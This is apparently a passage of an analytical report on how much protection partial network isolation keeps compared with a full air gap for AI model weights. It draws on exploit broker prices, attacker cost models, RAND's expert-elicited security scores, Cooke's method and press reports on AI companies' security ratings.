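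Counts are most reliable when one system has all of another's openings and some extra ones. When Manadhata and colleagues compared the channels of two email servers, Cyrus had every channel that Courier had and one more, so it scored worse on channels whatever weights they chose. Similarly, adding a gateway to an air-gapped network without changing anything else can only add ways in. But the air-gapped network may rely on USB drives that the gateway would replace. Each design then has an opening that the other lacks, and an analyst has to estimate how dangerous each opening is before ranking the designs.

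## How much does isolation raise the attacker's costs?

An analyst can estimate what an attacker would have to spend to use a gateway or a USB drive, even though counting can't rank the two. The analyst lists the steps of each attack, prices them, and compares the total with what the target is worth to the attacker. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a slide deck from a US national laboratory, divides the costs into those of discovering an opportunity, developing the attack and carrying it out.

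### Cost to break and work factor

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already judged codes this way. In Schechter's example, a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money.

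Schechter proposed measuring this cost with rewards. A company offers a fixed sum for every new flaw in its product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have a reason to claim it, so the cost to break the product should now be at least that sum. The owner of a gateway could do the same. But a foreign intelligence service would keep any flaw it found secret, and the reward doesn't measure the price of bribing a technician. The method therefore suits a gateway, which relies on software, better than an air gap.

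US defence researchers measured attackers' effort instead of money. In 2000 Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed the "adversary work factor", the amount of work an attacker must do to defeat a system. Bellevue University compares it to the ratings for how long a safe must withstand a burglar. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was running experiments on related ideas. In one, described in *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001), testers ran most attacks twice, first without automatic responses and then with them, and the responses improved security. *Layering Boundary Protections* (Johnson and Benzinger, 2000) found that extra layers at a network's boundary had a cumulative effect against outside attacks, but that attackers often had ways around them. The paper described its data as "limited corroboration".

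In a later test, in March 2005, two red teams attacked a specially defended system. BBN Technologies (2006) wanted the system to provide 12 hours of continuous service even though the attackers started from a favourable position. Twelve hours of work costs an attacker little. Ten testers at $200 an hour (invented figures) would cost $24,000, so the delay is worth much more if somebody uses it to stop the attack. Webber, Pal and colleagues (2003) count a defence as successful if it gives administrators time to respond. Their report, *Applications That Participate in Their Own Defense (APOD)*, covers earlier work at the same company. They also say they cared much more about keeping data intact than keeping it secret, so their project is little guide to the cost of stealing weights.

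### What an exploit costs

Brokers who buy exploits and sell them to governments sometimes publish what they will pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collects such lists as of early 2026. These are offers from Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates:

| What the exploit does | Published offer |
|---|---|
| Takes over a company firewall or router (Cisco, Fortinet and others) | Up to $100,000 |
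| Gives a user full control of a Windows or Linux machine | $100,000 |
| Takes over a Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| Breaks out of a virtual machine (VMware ESXi or Hyper-V) | $500,000 |
| Takes over a Windows computer without any action by the user | $1 million |
| Takes over an iPhone without any action by the user | $5 million to $7 million |

A firewall exploit costs at most a fiftieth as much as an iPhone exploit. TrendAI, a security vendor that runs its own flaw-buying programme, argues that exploits for such devices are underpriced for the access they give. A gateway built from an ordinary firewall may therefore add little to the cost of an attack. TrendAI's price tables do not cover exploits for data diodes or for the hardened gateways that classified networks use.

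List prices are also poor evidence of what buyers pay. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) separates offers from documented sales. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, publicly offered up to $20 million, but it paid Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, $1.3 million for eight exploits he had stolen, or about $162,500 each. The compilation cites this as support for a rule that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, but it gives no source for the rule, and $162,500 is less than 1% of $20 million. The $20 million offer may also have been for a much more valuable kind of exploit.

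Price lists can also be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive said rival brokers were probably paying more than their public lists showed because they hadn't updated them, SecurityWeek reports. Buyers also disagree about what a flaw is worth. US agencies offered the researcher Charlie Miller between $10,000 and $80,000 for the same Linux flaw, and he sold it for $50,000.

Even an accurate price would leave out much of the attacker's work. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) starts with the expected payoff and subtracts the costs of discovery, combining flaws, maintenance, exposure and loss of value over time. Researcher Mark Dowd says in the same paper that people badly underestimate maintenance, since any update to the target may break the exploit.

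### Pricing three designs

The next table uses Crowdfense's offers for the software and invented figures for everything else. The attacker wants to steal the weights from a protected server.

| Step | Ordinary connection | Filtered gateway | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server exploit, to enter the office network | $250,000 | $250,000 | Not needed |
| Firewall exploit, to pass the gateway | Not needed | $100,000 | Not needed |
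| Exploit for full control of the protected server | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Malware that works without outside commands (invented) | Not needed | Not needed | $300,000 |
| Recruited insider, tampered equipment or visit to the site (invented) | Not needed | Not needed | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $350,000 | $450,000 | $1,400,000 |

A link that only carries data inward would cost the attacker nearly as much to defeat as a full air gap, because they would still need someone or something to bring the weights out. A bandwidth cap would mostly make the theft take longer.

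The gateway adds $100,000 to the attacker's costs and the air gap adds $1,050,000. If money is all that matters, the share of the air gap's protection that the gateway retains depends on the attacker's budget, so it isn't simply the ratio of these figures, about a tenth. An attacker with $400,000 can afford only the attack on the ordinary connection, so the gateway retains 100% of the air gap's protection. An attacker with $1 million can defeat the gateway but not the air gap, so the gateway retains nothing. An attacker with $10 million can afford all three attacks, so neither form of isolation helps.

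The totals are even less reassuring when compared with the target's value. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who would otherwise have to train such a model could pay for the air-gap attack dozens of times over and still save money, so none of the three designs is strong enough by Schechter's test.

### RAND's objection

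The totals also assume that the attacker starts from nothing. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a flaw allowing remote control of the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has the flaw pays far less to use it again. States routinely build and maintain such capabilities for repeated use, so the marginal cost of one more operation may be a small part of the full price. Schechter anticipated this problem in a footnote, noting that the $1,000 example fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

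Suppose a state spends $5 million on an attack tool and expects to use it 50 times, so each use costs $100,000. Each use also risks exposing the tool, which would lead vendors to repair the flaws it exploits and make it useless. On the tenth use, the state risks losing the 40 remaining uses, worth $4 million. If a careless target has a 1% chance of exposing the tool, the expected loss is $40,000 and the operation costs $140,000 in total. A watchful target with a 20% chance raises the expected loss to $800,000 and the total to $900,000. Good detection therefore adds more to this attacker's costs than several firewall exploits would.

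Leaked price lists show the same pattern. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, in 2016 the spyware company NSO Group charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, a total of $115,000 a phone. Another hundred phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. The same compilation reports that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged $55,000 to break into Vietnam's economy ministry, about half of what Crowdfense offers for one firewall exploit. These are prices charged to customers, and none is for an isolated network, but they suggest that one more break-in can be very cheap.

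Attack tools also pass between groups. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* reports that a commercial surveillance operation, state-linked spies and criminals had all used Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. But Apple says the spyware attacks it sees on iPhones cost millions of dollars to develop and that attackers use them against very few people. One likely reason is that wider use would expose the attacks sooner.

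RAND's objection weakens the case for a gateway more than the case for an air gap. An exploit for a popular firewall works against every organisation that uses that firewall, but a bribed engineer is useful mainly at one company, so the state may have to recruit somebody new for each air-gapped target. The exception is a supplier that serves many targets, because tampering with its equipment once could give the state access to all of them.

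The attacker's risk of exposure also depends on the design. With a gateway, defenders can record everything that crosses in one place. Behind an air gap, machines send no reports to security companies, so defenders may be more likely to catch the person who brought in the attacker's software than to find the software itself.

### Costs that money measures poorly

Williams received an 87-month prison sentence. The prospect of such a sentence may matter more to a potential recruit than the size of the bribe. The state risks having a captured agent reveal other agents, and having a public trial damage its relations with the country it was spying on. A remote attacker risks much less, since police can't easily arrest somebody in another country.

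Some models of attackers count these risks separately. *Making Sound Design Decisions Using Quantitative Security Metrics* (2014) describes one that scores each possible attack by its cost, payoff and chance of detection, with weights that depend on the attacker. Adapted to a maximum budget and payoff of $10 million each, the score is

score = w₁ × (1 − cost / $10 million) + w₂ × (payoff / $10 million) + w₃ × (1 − chance of detection)

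The slides' example weights are 0.7 for cost, 0.2 for payoff and 0.1 for detection, which describe an attacker who mainly wants to save money. Swapping the cost and detection weights gives an attacker who mainly wants to avoid being caught. The table uses the totals from the three designs, a payoff of $10 million, and invented detection chances of 10% for the gateway attack and 60% for the air-gap attack.

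| Attacker | Score, gateway | Score, air gap | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly wants to save money | 0.96 | 0.84 | 12% |
| Mainly wants to avoid detection | 0.93 | 0.57 | 39% |

The risk of detection accounts for almost all of the cautious attacker's loss of interest. The extra $950,000 accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.36 drop in score. The scores aren't probabilities and would change with different weights, but they show how an air gap could deter a rich state for which the extra money is trivial.

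Delay can cost an attacker more than paying an insider. If a stolen model is worth $200 million today and its value halves every six months (invented figures), an attacker who spends a year recruiting an insider loses $150 million of that value, on top of the insider's $1 million.

How much these consequences deter an attacker depends on who bears them. Williams went to prison, and the Russian broker faced US sanctions. A government that thinks a model is vital to its security may accept both the arrests and the protests. Sandia's slides treat "detection unacceptable" as a characteristic of particular adversaries, so an analyst has to judge whether it fits the state in question. A state may also have cheaper physical options than the table assumes. RAND points out that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, though somebody still has to plug it in, and behind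 an air gap the signal needs a way out.

### How AI changes the price

AI models are making the software part of an attack cheaper. The most careful public review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model writes exploits for known flaws.

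The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so part of the increase may reflect higher spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That still saves money, because people spend less time checking the results.

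None of this gives the cost of an exploit in dollars. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still needed skilled people to direct the models and check their work, so labour was still part of the cost. Labour's share is probably shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. By February it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer think such abilities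 can be kept from malicious users.

### Does cheaper hacking favour the air gap?

If AI cut every software cost in the pricing table by 90%, the cost of the gateway attack would fall from $450,000 to $45,000. The cost of the air-gap attack would fall only from $1.4 million to $1.04 million, because the insider still wants $1 million. The air-gap attack would then cost 23 times as much as the gateway attack, up from three times. With a 98% cut, the gateway attack would cost $9,000, within the $10,000 that RAND assumes for a lone professional. Many more people could then attempt it, and P, the chance of success under partial isolation, would rise much more than A, the chance against a full air gap.

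This argument assumes that the attacker needs an insider. Stuxnet reportedly reached Natanz through hacked suppliers, and hacking a supplier is a software cost, so the 90% cut applies to it. If a $300,000 attack on a supplier can replace the $1 million insider, the air-gap attack costs $700,000 before the cut and $70,000 after it, about 1.6 times as much as the gateway attack in both cases. AI could also improve malware that has to run without contact with the attacker, which would remove one of the handicaps that air gaps impose.

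Defenders can use the same models, which may offset some of the advantage attackers gain from them. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks says that frontier models, including Mythos Preview and models from OpenAI, did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing in under three weeks.

The curl result suggests that models find few flaws in software that people have already checked thoroughly. A simple gateway with very little code could be checked that thoroughly, leaving few flaws for an attacker's model to find. An ordinary commercial firewall, with far more code and a $100,000 price on its flaws, is much less likely to meet that standard.

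Higher or lower prices may matter little to the most capable states. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A state with a budget that size could already afford every attack in the table, so cheaper exploits would mainly let it attack more targets at once.

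## How do experts estimate protection, and how reliable are their scores?

Attack costs are little help in assessing a state that can afford every attack, so analysts often ask specialists how likely such a state is to succeed. The main study of this kind for AI companies is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced the five security levels. Its experts judged how feasible 38 attack vectors were for each tier of attacker, and one of those vectors is getting digital access to an air-gapped network.

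### How RAND produced its scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 18 of whom worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, the kind under study. Eight of the 18 were senior security staff, six held other senior posts, and four were former employees now working as independent AI experts. The other 14 were six national security officials who specialised in information security, six prominent people from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, but these groups add up to 32. The experts from AI companies knew the systems well, but the six officials were more likely to have seen how the most capable states attack.

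The experts first gave their own feasibility estimates from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so an expert's silence could mean either agreement or ignorance. If, hypothetically, each expert commented on a third of the vectors, a typical vector would have had about eleven opinions, only two of them from government officials. People also tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so the tentative scores may have made the experts look more united than they were.

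RAND judged the "center of mass" of the experts' opinions rather than calculating an average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers. It also disregarded claims that contradicted known facts, such as a claim that a certain kind of attacker could not do something several such attackers had already done. That was sensible, but it may have pushed the scores up. A few public cases can refute an expert who calls an attack infeasible, but it is hard to refute one who calls an attack easy, because most failed attacks leave no record.

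### The scores for isolation

Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, a 3 means 40% to 60%, a 4 means 60% to 80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. These are the scores that bear most directly on isolation:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
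| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

An OC4 operation has ten times the budget and staff of an OC3 operation, yet both score 2 for getting into an air-gapped network. The panel apparently thought an air gap would usually keep out even a well-funded state operation, unless it was one of that state's top priorities. The score rises to 4 at OC5, so the panel expected the few top-priority operations to get in more often than not.

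Comparing attackers' chances of exploiting an individual zero-day with their chances of getting into an air-gapped network gives a rough idea of how much an air gap hinders each tier. At OC4, the chance of success is more than 80% for the zero-day and 20% to 40% for the air gap, a difference of at least 40 percentage points. At OC5, the difference is at most 40 points and could be close to zero. This fits the suspicion that an air gap helps least against the strongest attackers. The comparison is only rough because exploiting a zero-day and entering an isolated network are different steps, and many attacks need both.

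The last row shows the risk of relying on the air gap alone. The panel thought an attacker at OC3 or OC4 was much more likely to succeed with a bribe than to get into an air-gapped network. OC3 includes insiders as well as criminal groups, and RAND scored each attack for whichever attacker in the tier was best at it.

### From a score to a probability of theft

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker still needed other attacks to steal them. The table's scores therefore don't directly give A, the attacker's chance of success against a full air gap. For example, a score of 4 for an OC5 attacker means a 60% to 80% chance of success by RAND's definition, but A may fall outside that range.

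In an invented example, an OC5 attacker has a 70% chance of getting into the air-gapped network. Once inside, the attacker has a 60% chance of taking control of the server that holds the weights, and then a 30% chance of getting several terabytes out. The chance of completing the theft this way is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 13%. A could be higher, because the attacker might instead bribe an administrator or tamper with equipment. The score therefore isn't enough to determine even whether A is above or below 60%.

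RAND also told its experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, the lowest level, plus any specific defence the attack targeted. The air-gap score therefore seems to describe a company that isolates its network but otherwise has only basic protection. An SL5 system would also have strict guarding, device inspections and supervised access, which should make the same attack harder.

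RAND's list offers even less for estimating P, the chance that an attack succeeds under partial isolation, because none of its 38 vectors involves getting through a filtered gateway, a data diode or a capped link. The experts may well have had opinions about these, but RAND did not ask them for scores that would allow a comparison with a full air gap.

Even if it had, five broad bands would often be too coarse. In the earlier invented example of a very strong air gap, P is 5% and A is 1%. Both would score 1, although partial isolation leaves the owner with five times the risk.

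The width of the lowest band also affects the security levels. RAND introduces each defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the relevant attack. Side channels first score 2 at OC4, for example, and SL4 is the first level to require protection against the simplest attacks that pick up a machine's emissions. But an attack that works 15% of the time scores 1 and so counts as infeasible. Nine vectors (eight by the count in RAND's text) score 1 at OC3 and higher at OC4 or OC5. Their OC3 scores are consistent with each having a 10% chance of success or a 1% chance. If the attacks were independent, an OC3 attacker who tried all nine would have a 61% chance of succeeding with at least one in the first case and a 9% chance in the second.

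The definitions conflict on which attacker the score describes. A note under the table defines the score as the chance that an arbitrary attacker from the tier succeeds, but the instructions to the experts refer to the tier's most capable attacker. In a tier of 100 groups where one succeeds 70% of the time and the rest succeed 10% of the time, the first definition gives a score of 1 and the second gives 4.

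Finally, the scores include the attacker's willingness to attack, given the costs and risks. An armed break-in scores only 2 at OC4, which may mean that such states usually couldn't carry one out or that they usually wouldn't risk it. If the weights became valuable enough, a state might become willing, and the score would rise even if no one's abilities had changed.

### Where the experts disagreed

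RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about stronger attackers (OC4 and OC5) and about attacks that involve physical access, suppliers, spies or unusual routes into a network. Their answers varied especially on side channels and zero-days at scale. Air-gapped access counts as an unusual route, so its OC5 score is subject to disagreement about both the type of attack and the attacker.

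Each cell in the table contains a single number, so the table doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A score of 4 could come from a panel that unanimously put the chance at 70%, or from one in which half the experts said 95% and the other half said 45%. An owner deciding whether to build an air gap would want to know which had happened and, if the experts were split, why.

Experts disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. Both views imply that a full air gap is hardly worth building, so the case for one depends on the views in between. If SL3 is enough, then C, the chance of success against an ordinarily connected system, is already low for a company with SL3's other defences. If nothing stops an OC5 attacker, then C, P and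 A are all close to 100%. Either way, C − A is tiny and retained protection means very little.

The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones provided the most protection. That disagreement is probably the most damaging one for estimating retained protection, because a panel can endorse a list containing isolation, guards, staff vetting and careful monitoring without agreeing on what would happen if the isolation were weaker.

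Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, unjustified or infeasible. If each person independently had a 1% chance of helping a thief (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would help would be 18% with 20 people and more than 99% with 500. The number of people with access could therefore matter more to an owner's total risk than the choice between a gateway and an air gap. RAND suggests that software interfaces which make copying difficult could ease this conflict by letting people use the weights without being able to take them.

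The experts also disagreed about output caps. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to that work. Calculating transfer times doesn't show whether staff could work under a strict cap or whether a thief would use another route. The SL5 Task Force's 2026 draft standard doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it lets each owner choose the rate.

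### Testing the experts first

RAND treated its experts' opinions as roughly equal, apart from those that contradicted known facts. The main alternative is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the two qualities the test measures. A well-calibrated expert gives ranges that contain the true answer as often as the expert expects, and an informative expert gives narrow ranges. Both qualities are necessary, since an expert could always be right by giving a range as wide as zero to a billion.

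In the usual version, the expert gives three values for each question: one that the true answer has only a 5% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. These values create four ranges, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the actual shares, s:

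D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

The sum covers the four ranges, and D is zero for an expert whose answers match the expected shares exactly. With q test questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2qD. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times informativeness, and is zero if the calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff.

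Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions:

| | Cautious expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| D | 0.075 | 0.751 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness (invented) | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The overconfident expert gave narrower ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. If the cautious expert thinks an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through a gateway and the overconfident one thinks 5%, equal weights give 17.5%. Cooke's method gives 29.9% because it puts almost all the weight on the cautious expert. Relying this heavily on one person improves the estimate if the test questions reveal who understands gateways, but it is a serious mistake otherwise.

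Some evidence suggests that the tests detect real expertise. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens tested teachers and students at a technical training institution, and the teachers did significantly better on technical questions in both calibration and informativeness. Cooke and Goossens also compared three ways of combining experts' estimates in 45 cases. Cooke's method did best in 27 of them and beat equal weights in 44.

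But in those comparisons, each method's score was its calibration multiplied by its informativeness, the same formula Cooke's method uses to set its weights. As the 2022 paper points out, this may have favoured Cooke's method. A fairer trial would use some of the questions to set the weights and then test the combined estimates on other questions.

A good expert can score badly on a test of only ten questions, especially if the questions overlap. If five questions are all about last year's ransomware, an expert who overestimates one answer will probably overestimate the other four. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this overlap. In the invented example, if the ten questions held only as much information as five unrelated ones, the overconfident expert's calibration score would rise from 0.0018 to about 0.06. The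 expert would still get little weight, but the test would no longer be a strong reason to ignore their opinion.

### Elicitation in cybersecurity

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real ones, and good ones are hard to find in this field. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a system that weights security experts by Cooke's method and combines their judgements with data from a commercial product to estimate attack probabilities and issue alarms. One of its test questions was how many new types of ransomware had appeared over the last year. Someone who reads security news would have an advantage on that question, but it's much less clear that they could judge whether a foreign intelligence service would get through a data diode. An official who has spent a career on that problem might know little about ransomware and so be given little weight.

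Better questions for this purpose would be about past attempts to cross boundaries. For example, an owner could ask how many days a red team needed to get through a particular gateway, or how many unintended connections a network's automated tests found last year. Only organisations with private records could write such questions, and the answers would still mostly reflect attackers weaker than OC5.

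Asking experts to rank attacks avoids some of the difficulty. *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016) reports an exercise with 39 highly experienced experts at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The panel was larger than RAND's and included people who test systems and search for flaws professionally. They ranked attacks by difficulty and answered questions about each one, such as how inherently difficult it was and how easily an attacker could carry it out unnoticed.

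People often find it easier to say which of two attacks is harder than to give a number for how hard each one is. A panel could use such comparisons to decide whether a one-way link is safer than staff with USB drives, a question that counting openings can't settle. But a ranking doesn't show the size of the difference. Even if everyone ranks a gateway below an air gap, the gateway might retain 95% of the air gap's protection or only 5%.

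Experts did give probabilities in a more recent study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which examines whether AI models help criminal groups develop and deploy malware. From a baseline 25% chance of success without AI, the experts estimated how the chance would change with a model that could solve progressively harder hacking tasks. They thought the models of the time might raise it by 5% to 10%. The new chance would be 30% to 35% if the increase is in percentage points, but only about 26% to 28% if it is a proportion of the baseline.

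Twenty experts received invitations, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. With so few, one person can change the average a lot. If six experts say 30% and the seventh says 90%, the mean is 39%. But the study includes every expert's anonymised estimates, so a reader could spot the outlier and recalculate the mean, which isn't possible with RAND's table.

The fixed baseline is also worth copying. An analyst estimating retained protection could describe one company, one attacker and one period, then ask each expert for C, P and A together. An expert who is generally pessimistic about security would give higher numbers for all three, and part of that pessimism would cancel out in the ratio.

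The analyst would still have to decide how to combine the experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives 0.90, 0.30 and 0.10 for C, P and A, so partial isolation retains 75% of the protection. Another gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so it retains 50%. Averaging the two percentages gives about 63%. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.925, 0.60 and 0.475, and therefore 72%. The second method gives more weight to the expert who thinks the air gap helps a lot. Publishing both experts' numbers would be more useful than either average.

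### RAND's second panel

Extending the framework from weights to algorithmic insights (the techniques behind AI progress) gave RAND a chance to improve its procedure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the result on 20 July 2026. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

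According to the description of the method, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to judge, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could mitigate it. They then combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. But a later chapter says the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5 at each tier, as in the 2024 study. This difference matters because yes-or-no votes measure agreement more than probability. If all twenty experts gave an attack a 60% chance of working and therefore called it feasible, it would presumably get the same top score as an attack they all considered certain to work.

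The team also calculated "gap scores" by comparing the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defences, and used them to adjust the security levels. The study therefore came closer than the 2024 scores to assessing a well-defended system. A gap score still isn't the probability that an attack succeeds, because it is only the difference between two ratings.

The new benchmarks do contain a useful comparison between partial isolation and an air gap. At the fourth level, RAND calls for air-gapped production networks to protect insights but accepts a connection with a hardware cap on its output for weights. RAND therefore calls for a full air gap one level earlier for insights, because they are small enough to leave through a capped line.

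The experts consistently named human intelligence as the most serious kind of threat, including employees who give away secrets in casual conversation. An air gap doesn't prevent that. For this asset, A is probably high however well the isolation works, so the difference between P and A may be a small part of the owner's total risk.

This panel also disagreed about the higher levels. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protection, such as shielding against emissions, was necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential against states. They may have known about attacks that the others had never seen, or their careers may have made them overestimate how common such attacks are.

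The choice of experts can determine the score. Imagine that cybersecurity specialists put the chance of a successful side-channel attack at 10% and intelligence specialists put it at 70%. A panel of fifteen cybersecurity specialists and five intelligence specialists would average 25%, or a score of 2 on RAND's 2024 scale. With the proportions reversed, the average would be 55%, or a score of 3. The actual panel included three specialists in human intelligence attacks but only one each in supply-chain and radio attacks, so its scores for some specialised attacks may depend heavily on one person's knowledge.

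The workshop's judgements were also 14 months old when RAND published them. The slower of the AI Security Institute's two estimates is that AI models' hacking abilities double every eight months, and even at that rate they would have more than tripled in that time. This probably matters more for software attacks, including those against a gateway, than for bribery and shielding. RAND collected later feedback on the draft, but mainly to find missing, redundant or badly described attacks and defences.

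### Rating OpenAI and Anthropic

The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on the RAND scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper learned of the ratings from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, said that AI companies could do much more and should be required to.

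EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) repeated the story, but their coverage isn't independent confirmation. Reuters could not verify the story.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to an exact rating, because SL3 depends on whether two independent layers protect the weights, how the company controls its servers and how well it monitors its staff, and an outsider can't easily check these. But an inspection could also have found weaknesses that outsiders had missed, so the objection doesn't show that the rating was too low.

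Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 supports the general conclusion. Faisal reports that Anthropic described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders and states that attack with chains of new zero-days are "out of scope" for now. It also said that every other frontier developer falls short and that it is investing heavily to close the gap. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings. The claim about other developers is less trustworthy because it makes Anthropic's position look more normal.

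A rating of "at or just below" SL3 is also imprecise, because it could describe a company that lacks one minor measure or one with a serious weakness. RAND wrote in 2024 that the levels were not meant to be a standard, and that a company might achieve the same goals by slightly different means. It also gave no probability that an OC4 attacker would defeat an SL3 system. "Highly vulnerable" is a fair warning about a system designed to stop criminals, but it can't be turned into a value for C.

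If the ratings are roughly right, they help us choose a baseline. The leading AI companies are much better defended than the SL1 company that RAND's experts had in mind, so using the 2024 scores unadjusted would overstate C for these companies.

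## Why is there so little comparative data on the most capable attackers?

The most direct way to estimate how much protection partial isolation retains would be to follow many similar organisations, some connected, some partially isolated and some air-gapped, and count how many lose data to the same kind of attacker. Nobody has published such a study of state attackers, so analysts must rely on expert opinion. More research money would fix only some of the causes of this shortage of data.

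### Few attacks, mostly secret

Even the most advanced states rarely carry out top-priority operations (OC5), according to RAND, because each one needs a dedicated team and immense resources. One of the few public figures dates from 2011, when US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. If one in twenty of those targeted an air-gapped network (an invented share), a full year of operations by one of the world's most capable attackers would yield about a dozen cases.

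Outsiders hear about very few of their attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody outside government can check this, but it is plausible because attackers want to reuse their methods and victims are often embarrassed. RAND concludes that an analysis of detected attacks would underestimate both how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are.

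RAND is probably right about how often these attacks happen. Their feasibility is less clear, because secrecy hides failed attacks too. Suppose the public record contains ten successful operations and no failures, while classified files hold another 90 successes and 300 failures. Someone who saw only the public record might conclude that these attackers always succeed, but their real success rate would be 25% (100 of 400).

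### Breaches that nobody has found yet

Some breaches are unknown even to the victim. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so an organisation that a study records as safe may already have lost its data.

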